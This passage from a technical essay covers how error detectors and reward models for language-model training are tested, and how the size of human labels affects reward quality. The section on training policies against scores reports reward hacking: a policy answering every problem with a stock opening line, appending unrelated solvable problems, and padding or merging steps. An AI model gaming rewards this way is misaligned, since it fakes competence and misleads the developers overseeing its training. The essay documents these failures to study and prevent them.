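Results on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. CH-Wang and colleagues trained detectors on each kind and tested them on both, scoring whole responses. On news summaries, the detector trained on natural errors had an F1 of 0.75 on natural errors but 0.17 on planted ones. The annotation instructions differed between the two sets, which may explain part of this gap. Dialogue and restaurant descriptions didn't have this problem with instructions in the same form, but detectors trained on planted errors still scored 11 and 19 points lower, respectively, on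 natural errors than detectors trained on natural ones.

### Corrected twins and harmless edits

Every planted error has a corrected version, which is the original text. A reader's minimal correction of a natural error provides one too. Changing "50" to "60" should lower the score at that position and leave the scores of the seven tokens before it unchanged. The detector that marks "its" fails this test because its score for "its" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, although that word was fine in both versions. A detector that reads from left to right gives "its" the same score in both versions because the text up to that word is identical, so the test only checks whether its score at the changed position falls.

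Harmless edits serve as a control because they should not change the score. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, applied both kinds of edit to solutions from ProcessBench and scored the results with two 7-billion-parameter process reward models. The table gives the average change in each whole solution's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
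| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Changes of wording had little effect on either model's scores, as they should, but Skywork's scores fell much less than Qwen's when the solution no longer fitted the question. Some of the figures call for caution. The paper's text says that Skywork catches unrelated questions and Qwen largely misses them, but the averages suggest the opposite. GPT-4o checked that the added assumptions were present, which doesn't guarantee that they made the solutions wrong.

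Changing only the question would also make a good test of placement. If the train problem gave the distance as 150 km, the sentence "its speed is 180 / 3 = 60 km/h" would be wrong because of "180", and the highest score should move there.

### Moving the edges of the flags

A developer can also test a detector without new labels by dropping the first token of every flagged span. This lowers the span score of the detector that marks "its" from 0.9 to 0.1 but doesn't change the other two detectors' scores. The developer can also widen each span by a token or two. If many span scores rise, the detector's scores often peak just outside the flagged spans.

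Retraining with shifted flags tests the method that produced the scores. If the flags were extended to include "In 4" from the second sentence, copying would label both new tokens bad, but a method that has located the error should still give them low scores. Stable scores don't prove that the placement is right, because a detector that always marked "=" would pass all of these boundary tests, though it would fail with a corrected twin.

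### When a policy trains on the scores

These tests use existing text. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) instead searches for altered solutions that score higher after a change that verifiably affected their correctness. Reinforcement learning does a similar search on a much larger scale, because it makes any high-reward response more common. Unlike a correct solution, which usually solves one problem, a trick that raises the score may work on all of them.

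Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only a process reward model for reward. With a small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

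The Qwen reward was the lowest score of any step. This rule made step rewards usable in *Stop Summation*. An opening line solves nothing, but it gets full marks under this rule because it makes no claim that could be wrong.

To find out what the Skywork model had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so 43% of the gain came from wording. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but accuracy was too low for it to have come mainly from correct solutions. Before training, rephrasing had lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. The earlier test used the larger Skywork model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests how a scorer can pass a test on existing text and fail on text that a policy has learned to write.

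The policy was small and the problems were very hard, so it seldom wrote a correct solution for training to reinforce. Stronger policies exploit rewards too. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a reward model that judges each step in words before giving a verdict on the solution. They observed three exploits:

- With no rules about format, the policy followed its failed attempt with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model judged the added problem instead. The reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy fell almost to zero.
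- When 40% of the reward was the share of steps judged correct, the policy split simple arithmetic into many steps. One problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later. If two steps were wrong in both versions, the share of correct steps would rise from 89% to 95%.
- When the reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, the policy put its entire solution into a single step.

Allowing only one answer, with nothing after it, stopped the policy from adding solved problems. Under that rule, training with a reward based only on the final verdict gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on answer checks.

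Step scores helped when Rahman and colleagues used them only to decide which steps to penalize in failed solutions and which to reward in successful ones. They penalized steps judged wrong and rewarded steps judged correct, and accuracy on three of the benchmarks rose from 41.1% to 44.0%. But without a penalty for extra steps, this method also encouraged padding, and the reward model missed more errors as solutions grew longer.

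Reward models can exploit their own training rewards in the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques resembling human ones. When the reward measured how many points from the human critiques it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A reward that also measured precision worked for longer, but the model eventually began repeating identical critiques. Its reward for resembling human critiques then rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

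*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that sound deduction and a guess with invented reasoning can look identical to an evaluator. Penalizing flagged reasoning can therefore hide a fault without fixing it.

### Probes as a source of reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct invented facts in its own long answers. One probe locates entities and another estimates how likely each is to be invented. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the model writes a short follow-up that keeps, corrects or withdraws the claim.

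These two probes select what the policy has to reconsider. The reward comes from two other probes, one for corrections and one for withdrawals, and from checks by the original model that the follow-up is readable and specific. Each reward covers a whole follow-up, about 180 tokens on average, so the experiment tests probes as rewards but doesn't test credit for single tokens.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activations during training, the policy might raise its reward by changing those activations without improving what it writes.

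After 360 training steps, the policy's answers contained 10% fewer invented facts even without follow-ups, and made about as many claims as before. The reduction reached 58% when the system inserted follow-ups into the answers, choosing the best of 32 each time. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's own written ratings became more likely to invent facts.

The two probes that find invented entities were about as accurate after training as before. They caught roughly 62% of invented entities in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained policy's, with about 1.2 and 1.3 false alarms per answer respectively. This is weak evidence that probes stay accurate under optimisation, because training never rewarded the policy for changing these two probes' scores.

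The evidence for the reward probes is less direct. As graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also labelled the probes' training data, the share of detected errors that the policy properly corrected rose from 4% to 17%, and the share that it properly withdrew rose from 13% to 36%. Training on the probes' scores therefore improved the follow-ups, at least by Gemini's grading. When the probes were used to select among follow-ups, success rates were also nearly the same with the frozen model's activations as with the trained policy's.

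Using the reward probes to choose among 32 follow-ups raised the success rate by 14 percentage points before training but by only 3 points afterwards. The trained policy's follow-ups may have become more alike, or the probes may have become worse at ranking them. Prasad and colleagues don't report the probes' AUC on the trained policy's text, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

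The reward also taught the policy to change flagged claims even when they were true, because a follow-up that kept the original claim earned nothing. Before training, the policy left a true claim unchanged after a false alarm in 29% to 43% of cases, depending on the run. After training, it almost never did. The 58% figure is already net of the resulting errors, but a detector with more false alarms would cause more of them.

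Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still defeat the probes. A developer can watch for this by having people label a fresh sample of the policy's output every few hundred training steps and comparing their labels with the scores. Repeating the original test isn't enough, because its examples come from an earlier version of the policy.

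## Which size of label gives the most reliable reward

A developer who collects new labels has to decide how much text each label should cover. Comparisons of "sentence-level" and "token-level" rewards don't always help, because these terms can refer to the size of any of three units. The labelled unit is the stretch of text that a person judges, the scored unit is the stretch that gets one score from the reward model, and the rewarded unit is the stretch whose tokens share one reward during policy training.

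The unit a person labels and the unit a model scores often differ in size. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes an outcome reward model trained by copying one verdict per solution to every token, so the model can score unfinished text. The scored unit can be smaller than anything a person has judged. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer on final answers, finds the first step that lowers the scorer's confidence by more than a set fraction, and labels that step as the first error for further training. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) compares a scorer trained on final answers with one trained on model-supplied step scores, so both need the same human labelling.

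Only changing the labelled unit changes what annotators have to do. Experiments that vary the scored or rewarded unit can show how to use existing labels better, but not which labels to collect.

### What a smaller label gains and loses

A smaller label leaves fewer tokens that could be at fault, but people place it less consistently, as Wu and colleagues found when they compared sentence labels with exact span boundaries. How much time a smaller label adds depends on the objection. If a reader has to find the mistake to reject an answer, marking it adds little time, but if the objection is to tone or style, judging the whole answer may be much quicker than marking spans.

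A developer can later expand a span flag to cover its whole sentence, as Wu and colleagues did, but can't recover the span from a sentence flag. If both labels took the same time and readers caught the same errors with each, there would be no reason to ask for the larger one. However, the translators in the study by Zouhar and colleagues often gave a damaged text a lower score without marking the damage, so a score for the whole text can contain information that the marks lack.

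### A hundred hours of labels

Suppose a developer can pay for 100 annotator hours. At six minutes a response, the time that Wu and colleagues' workers took to mark errors, this buys 1,000 labelled responses. Let each response have ten sentences of nine tokens, and let half of the responses contain one decisive token. The calculation also needs assumptions about how good the labels are:

- Readers who give one verdict per response reject 75% of the bad responses and 15% of the good ones.
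- Readers who flag sentences flag 65% of the bad sentences and 2% of the good ones.
- Readers who mark spans use marks of three tokens, cover half of the decisive tokens, and add 200 false marks.

The detection rates for verdicts and spans roughly follow the planted-error test by Zouhar and colleagues. Their translators scored 86% of the damaged texts lower, which is consistent with noticing 72% of the errors and guessing at random on the rest. The 65% detection rate for sentences is a guess between the verdict and span rates, and the false-alarm rates are also guesses.

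A single flag proves little, but a mistake that recurs collects flags faster than harmless text does. Write h for the probability that a label flags the mistake and b for the probability that it flags an average harmless token. Each occurrence of the mistake then adds, on average,

$$h\log_2\frac{h}{b}+(1-h)\log_2\frac{1-h}{1-b}$$

bits of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds that the token is bad. Raising the odds a hundredfold takes 6.6 bits. The last column gives the rarest mistake that would occur often enough in 1,000 responses.

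| Labelled unit | h | b | Bits per occurrence | Occurrences needed | Rarest mistake exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 75% | 45% | 0.27 | 25 | 1 in 40 responses |
| Sentence | 65% | 5% | 1.90 | 3.5 | 1 in 290 responses |
| Span | 50% | 1.2% | 2.20 | 3.0 | 1 in 330 responses |

Labels on whole responses are unreliable because about half of all harmless tokens are in a response with a mistake elsewhere. Sentence and span labels are almost equally reliable, and which is better depends on how many errors readers find. If span labels covered 65% of the decisive tokens, they would reveal mistakes as rare as 1 in 460. If they covered less than about 45%, sentence labels would be more reliable.

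Unlike verdicts and sentence flags, spans can separate "50" from the "km/h" that follows it, which is another advantage the table leaves out. If the decisive token is equally likely to be first, second or third in a three-token mark, a third of the marks leave out the token after it. Since readers mark half of the mistakes, about one mistake in six gets a mark that separates the two tokens.

The time each label takes matters as much as agreement. Wu and colleagues' workers took about a minute and a half to read and compare each answer. At that rate per verdict, workers can give 4,000 verdicts in 100 hours, enough to detect mistakes as rare as 1 in 160. Sentence flags can detect even rarer mistakes in the same time, and verdicts would match them only if each took about 50 seconds.

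The ranking reverses if only one response in ten contains a mistake. Whole-response verdicts that take a minute and a half each can then detect mistakes as rare as 1 in 580, compared with about 1 in 380 for sentence flags or spans, because a rejected response seldom contains a second mistake that could have caused the rejection. Whether to label whole responses or smaller units therefore depends on how long a verdict takes and how common mistakes are. The choice between sentences and spans depends on how many errors readers catch.

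All these figures assume that readers miss errors at random and that the scorer recognizes a recurring mistake as the same one. The second assumption is easier to meet for a stock phrase than for a wrong division, which has different numbers each time.

### Changing the scored and rewarded units

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for four sizes of unit: responses, sentences, segments and tokens. All four used the same set of about 700,000 preferences between whole responses, so the labelled unit and the human effort were the same. "Sentences" here also end at commas and colons. A new segment begins at any token that is hard for the original model to predict, so a word or stock phrase tends to stay in one piece.

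They then trained a small model, Phi3-mini, against each reward model. Two further runs used different sizes for the scored and rewarded units. Both benchmarks measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Scored unit | Rewarded unit | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 18.9% | 25.1% |
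| Response | Response | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence | Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Segment | Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Token | Token | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| Segment | Response | 27.2% | 30.9% |
| Response | Segment | 14.4% | 11.1% |

Training the reward model to score segments instead of whole responses made almost no difference when the policy still got one reward per response. When the policy got a reward for each segment instead, its AlpacaEval score rose by about four points. The gain therefore came from rewarding segments, but it required a reward model trained to score them. A reward model trained only on complete responses scored segments so poorly that the policy ended up worse than before training.

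Segment rewards did best with all three starting models. Token rewards did better than response rewards on both benchmarks with two of the models, but with Phi3-mini they did worse on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues argue that a token is often only a fragment of a word, whose contribution depends on later tokens that the reward model hasn't processed yet. In one of their examples, the token-level model kept giving high rewards to parts of a sentence that the policy was repeating, while the segment-level model gave the repeats low ones.

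The best segment length is hard to determine from the paper because it gives two inconsistent ranges for the average length under the best settings, 10 to 22 tokens and about three to seven words.

Reward scaling mattered more than unit size. The main method adjusts each segment's reward for its position in the response. With one fixed scale for all positions, or no scaling, the segment-level policy scored 17% to 20% on AlpacaEval, about the same as before training. Comparisons between unit sizes can therefore depend on how carefully the developers tuned each size.

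How a segment's reward was divided among its tokens also had a large effect. Splitting it equally gave the results in the table. Repeating the full reward on every token lowered the scores to 26.3% on AlpacaEval and 23.0% on Arena-Hard and made the answers much shorter, probably because repetition multiplied the penalties on long text. Putting the whole reward on the last token made the answers longer and gave the lowest AlpacaEval score of the three, 26.0%, but the highest Arena-Hard score, 39.1%.

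*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also kept the human labels fixed, using 64,000 preferences between whole responses, and varied only the unit that the reward model scored. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the sentence-level model was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a response-level model and 76.4% for a token-level one.

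Their model scores a sentence by the change it makes to the score of the text so far, and adds up the changes with learned weights:

$$R(y)=\sum_i w_i\,\big[R(c_1,\dots,c_i)-R(c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})\big]$$

Here c_i is the i-th sentence. If all the weights are equal, the middle terms cancel, leaving the score of the full response minus that of the prompt, which is an ordinary response-level reward model. The equal-weight version scored 78.0%, the same as the response-level model. Splitting the text into sentences did not improve accuracy by itself, so the gain depended on learning how to weight them. Most of the gain came from reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.9%.

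RewardBench compares whole responses, so it doesn't show whether the sentence scores were right. The evidence from policy training is mixed. The policy trained on sentence rewards won 58.5% of comparisons with the one trained on response rewards. After a correction for length, it won only 51.4%, which is too close to 50% to count as a gain with 805 prompts. A policy that got its sentence rewards from a response-level model lost clearly, as in the experiments by Yin and colleagues. Poor sentence boundaries also hurt performance. When a weaker program split the text, the policy won only 39% of comparisons with the main version.

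Scoring sentences did slightly worse than scoring whole responses on AlpacaEval in one study and better in the other. The studies may not have measured the same thing, because Yin and colleagues split the text at commas and averaged the scores, while Qiu and colleagues used a trained segmenter and learned weights.

### Changing the labelled unit

*MT-RewardTree* changes the labelled unit by using token-level pairs, which helped a model choose the next token. But Feng and colleagues report that the same model picked the better of two independently written translations only 63% of the time, compared with 78% for an existing ranking model trained on other data. Software produced all the new labels, so the experiment doesn't compare how much human effort different sizes of label take.

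The experiments that come closest to comparing kinds of human label are in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

| Policy learned from | Solutions chosen by | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning |
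|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone got nearly as many answers right but left much more wrong reasoning. Most of that difference came from human-written solutions. Only the last two rows differ in the labels for the reward model, and the gap between them is smaller than the uncertainty. The 3.5%, for example, could be as low as 0.5% if both raters had to find an error, or as high as 6.5% if only one did. The step labels also took more human work, because people had to read 1,560 solutions, while a program can check final answers.

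Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels on harder problems, using a stronger model and far more labels. Their outcome reward model did worse even though it trained on about ten times as many solutions. Because the two training sets differed, they ran a second comparison in which a large reward model supplied the labels instead of human annotators. Every reward model then trained on the same solutions with only the labels differing, and step labels did better at every size tested, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem.

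The studies may disagree partly because they used different problems. Zheng and colleagues found that few correct answers in school arithmetic hide a wrong step, so labeling the final answer is almost as good as labeling the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues even found that their outcome reward model's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. Hidden errors are several times as common on the competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used.

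Hidden errors don't fully explain why step labels work better, though. When the same large reward model supplies both kinds of label, step labels still beat verdicts on whole solutions, even though those verdicts can reject a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. The remaining difference is that step labels show where the mistake is. This comparison is the cleanest evidence that smaller labels contain more useful information, but its simulated annotator applied the same standard every time. Human labels may lose some of that advantage when people disagree about where a solution fails.

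### What theory says about outcome labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether labels on whole runs are inherently harder to learn from than labels on steps. Suppose that a developer has n runs of H steps each and knows only the total reward of each run. The developer fits a reward function for single steps, r̂, so that its sums match the totals. For any policy π, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in its estimated reward is then at most a constant times

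$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where |ℛ| is the number of reward functions under consideration. Learning from totals therefore costs more than learning from step rewards by at most a polynomial in H, such as H² or H³, and not by something exponential like 2^H.

The result requires that the total be the sum of the step rewards and that the true reward function be among those considered. The runs must be independent samples from a single old policy, and that policy must have tried, reasonably often, everything that π does. C measures this coverage as the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often π takes the action in that situation to how often the old policy did.

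Coverage of single actions is enough, which is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards can cancel within a run. For example, a reward function might rate the first half of a run one point too high and the second half one point too low. The proof relies on different runs passing through the same situation. If many first halves lead to the same point and many second halves continue from it, the errors can cancel in every combination only if they are nearly constant, and constant errors don't affect which policy is best. The theorem therefore guarantees a good estimate of a policy's total reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the fitted rewards assign blame to the right step.

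Text generated token by token mostly lacks this feature, because the situation is the entire prefix and two different openings never lead to the same one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that coverage of single actions then essentially becomes coverage of whole responses. If training makes each of 20 tokens 1.5 times as likely, the whole response becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely, and the number of labelled responses that the bound requires grows in proportion. Real reward models treat similar prefixes alike, which may make learning much easier, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

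Polynomial factors can also add many labelled runs. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study the case where the goal is the sum of the step rewards. To come within ε of the best policy in a task with H steps, a learner with one label per run needs a number of runs proportional to H⁴/ε², while the known lower limit with step rewards is H³/ε². The extra factor of H is unavoidable, even in a task with only two possible actions at each step and nothing else to learn. With ten steps, that suggests roughly ten times as many labelled runs.

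Learning from whole-run labels can take far more runs when a run counts as good only if every step is good, which is closer to how a mathematical solution works. Suppose a run has ten steps, each with one right option and one wrong one, and the old policy chose at random. Only one run in 1,024 succeeds, and the other 1,023 get the same label, which gives almost no information about where they failed. Ren and Xie prove that for runs of H steps like these, any learner may need a number of runs proportional to 2^H. Labels on every step would reveal the right options after a few runs. First-error labels would help less on this fixed data, because a label reaches the tenth step only when the first nine are right, which happens once in 512 runs.

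A trained policy is much better than random. If it gets each step right nine times in ten, about 35% of its ten-step solutions succeed, so the solution labels vary enough to be informative. That may be why LCA could come close to full step labels with only one reliable verdict per solution.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reaches similar conclusions for a policy that collects new data as it learns. Under a comparable coverage condition, outcome labels need at most about H times as many runs as step rewards. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem in which a learner that sees only outcomes needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function. It warns against the common practice of fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it, because errors in the reward model can keep the policy from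 collecting the data that would correct them.

Human flags can be worth collecting in practice even where theory shows no large gap between step labels and final-answer labels. The bounds are stated in runs, not hours of reading, so they don't account for how little extra time it may take to mark a span. Much of the text that people flag also has no final answer that a program could check. Where one exists, checking it takes almost no effort, and extra runs may be a better use of the budget than step labels.

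### Mixing sizes

Developers can combine labels of different sizes. Uesato and colleagues built their step-level reward model by taking the one trained on final answers and training it further on the 1,560 solutions that people had labelled. To make the most of the human labels, they chose problems on which the policy's most common answer was wrong. The gain was small, as the table showed, but school arithmetic left little room for improvement. Gan and colleagues gained more on ProcessBench by combining step and outcome labels.

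Which solutions get labeled can matter as much as the size of the label. Lightman and colleagues filled 80% of their selection with the most convincing solutions that had wrong answers, and the rest with the most convincing of those that remained. Selecting solutions this way more than doubled the usefulness of simulated labels. When they updated the selection model as labels came in, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify. Selection also limits how a developer can reuse the data. They considered their dataset, PRM800K, unsuitable by itself for training an outcome reward model because it contains so many wrong solutions.

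Under the budget assumptions above, a developer could instead spend 90 hours on sentence flags, covering 900 responses and producing about 290 correct flags and 170 false ones. The remaining ten hours would give a second reader 78 seconds per flagged sentence to pick out the word at fault or reject the flag. The figures for this mixture are calculated, not experimental results. Marking spans in all 1,000 responses covered 250 decisive tokens, so the mixture does better if the second reader finds the right word in more than about 85% of the correctly flagged sentences. That seems realistic for arithmetic errors, but 78 seconds may be too short to check a date or a citation.

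Annotators can also give quick verdicts first, then mark spans only in the responses they reject. If one response in ten is bad, 2,000 verdicts at a minute and a half each take 50 hours and reject 420 responses, 150 of them bad. Marking spans in those 420 takes another 42 hours and covers 75 decisive tokens, compared with 50 from marking 1,000 responses chosen at random. If half of the responses are bad, the two-stage method covers 208 decisive tokens, compared with 250 from random marking, because the first pass spends half the available time finding bad responses that are already common.

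Marking spans only where two readers disagree would be less efficient. If each reader independently rejects 75% of bad responses, both reject 56%, they disagree on 38%, and both accept 6%. Marking only the disputed responses would skip the errors that both readers noticed, which are probably the easiest to locate. Disputed responses are more useful for improving the instructions because they show where readers apply different standards.

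Choosing responses by disagreement between two models has the same drawback, and models with similar training may also miss the same errors. Whatever rule the developer uses, people should also mark a random sample of the responses it leaves out, so that the developer can estimate how many errors the rule misses.
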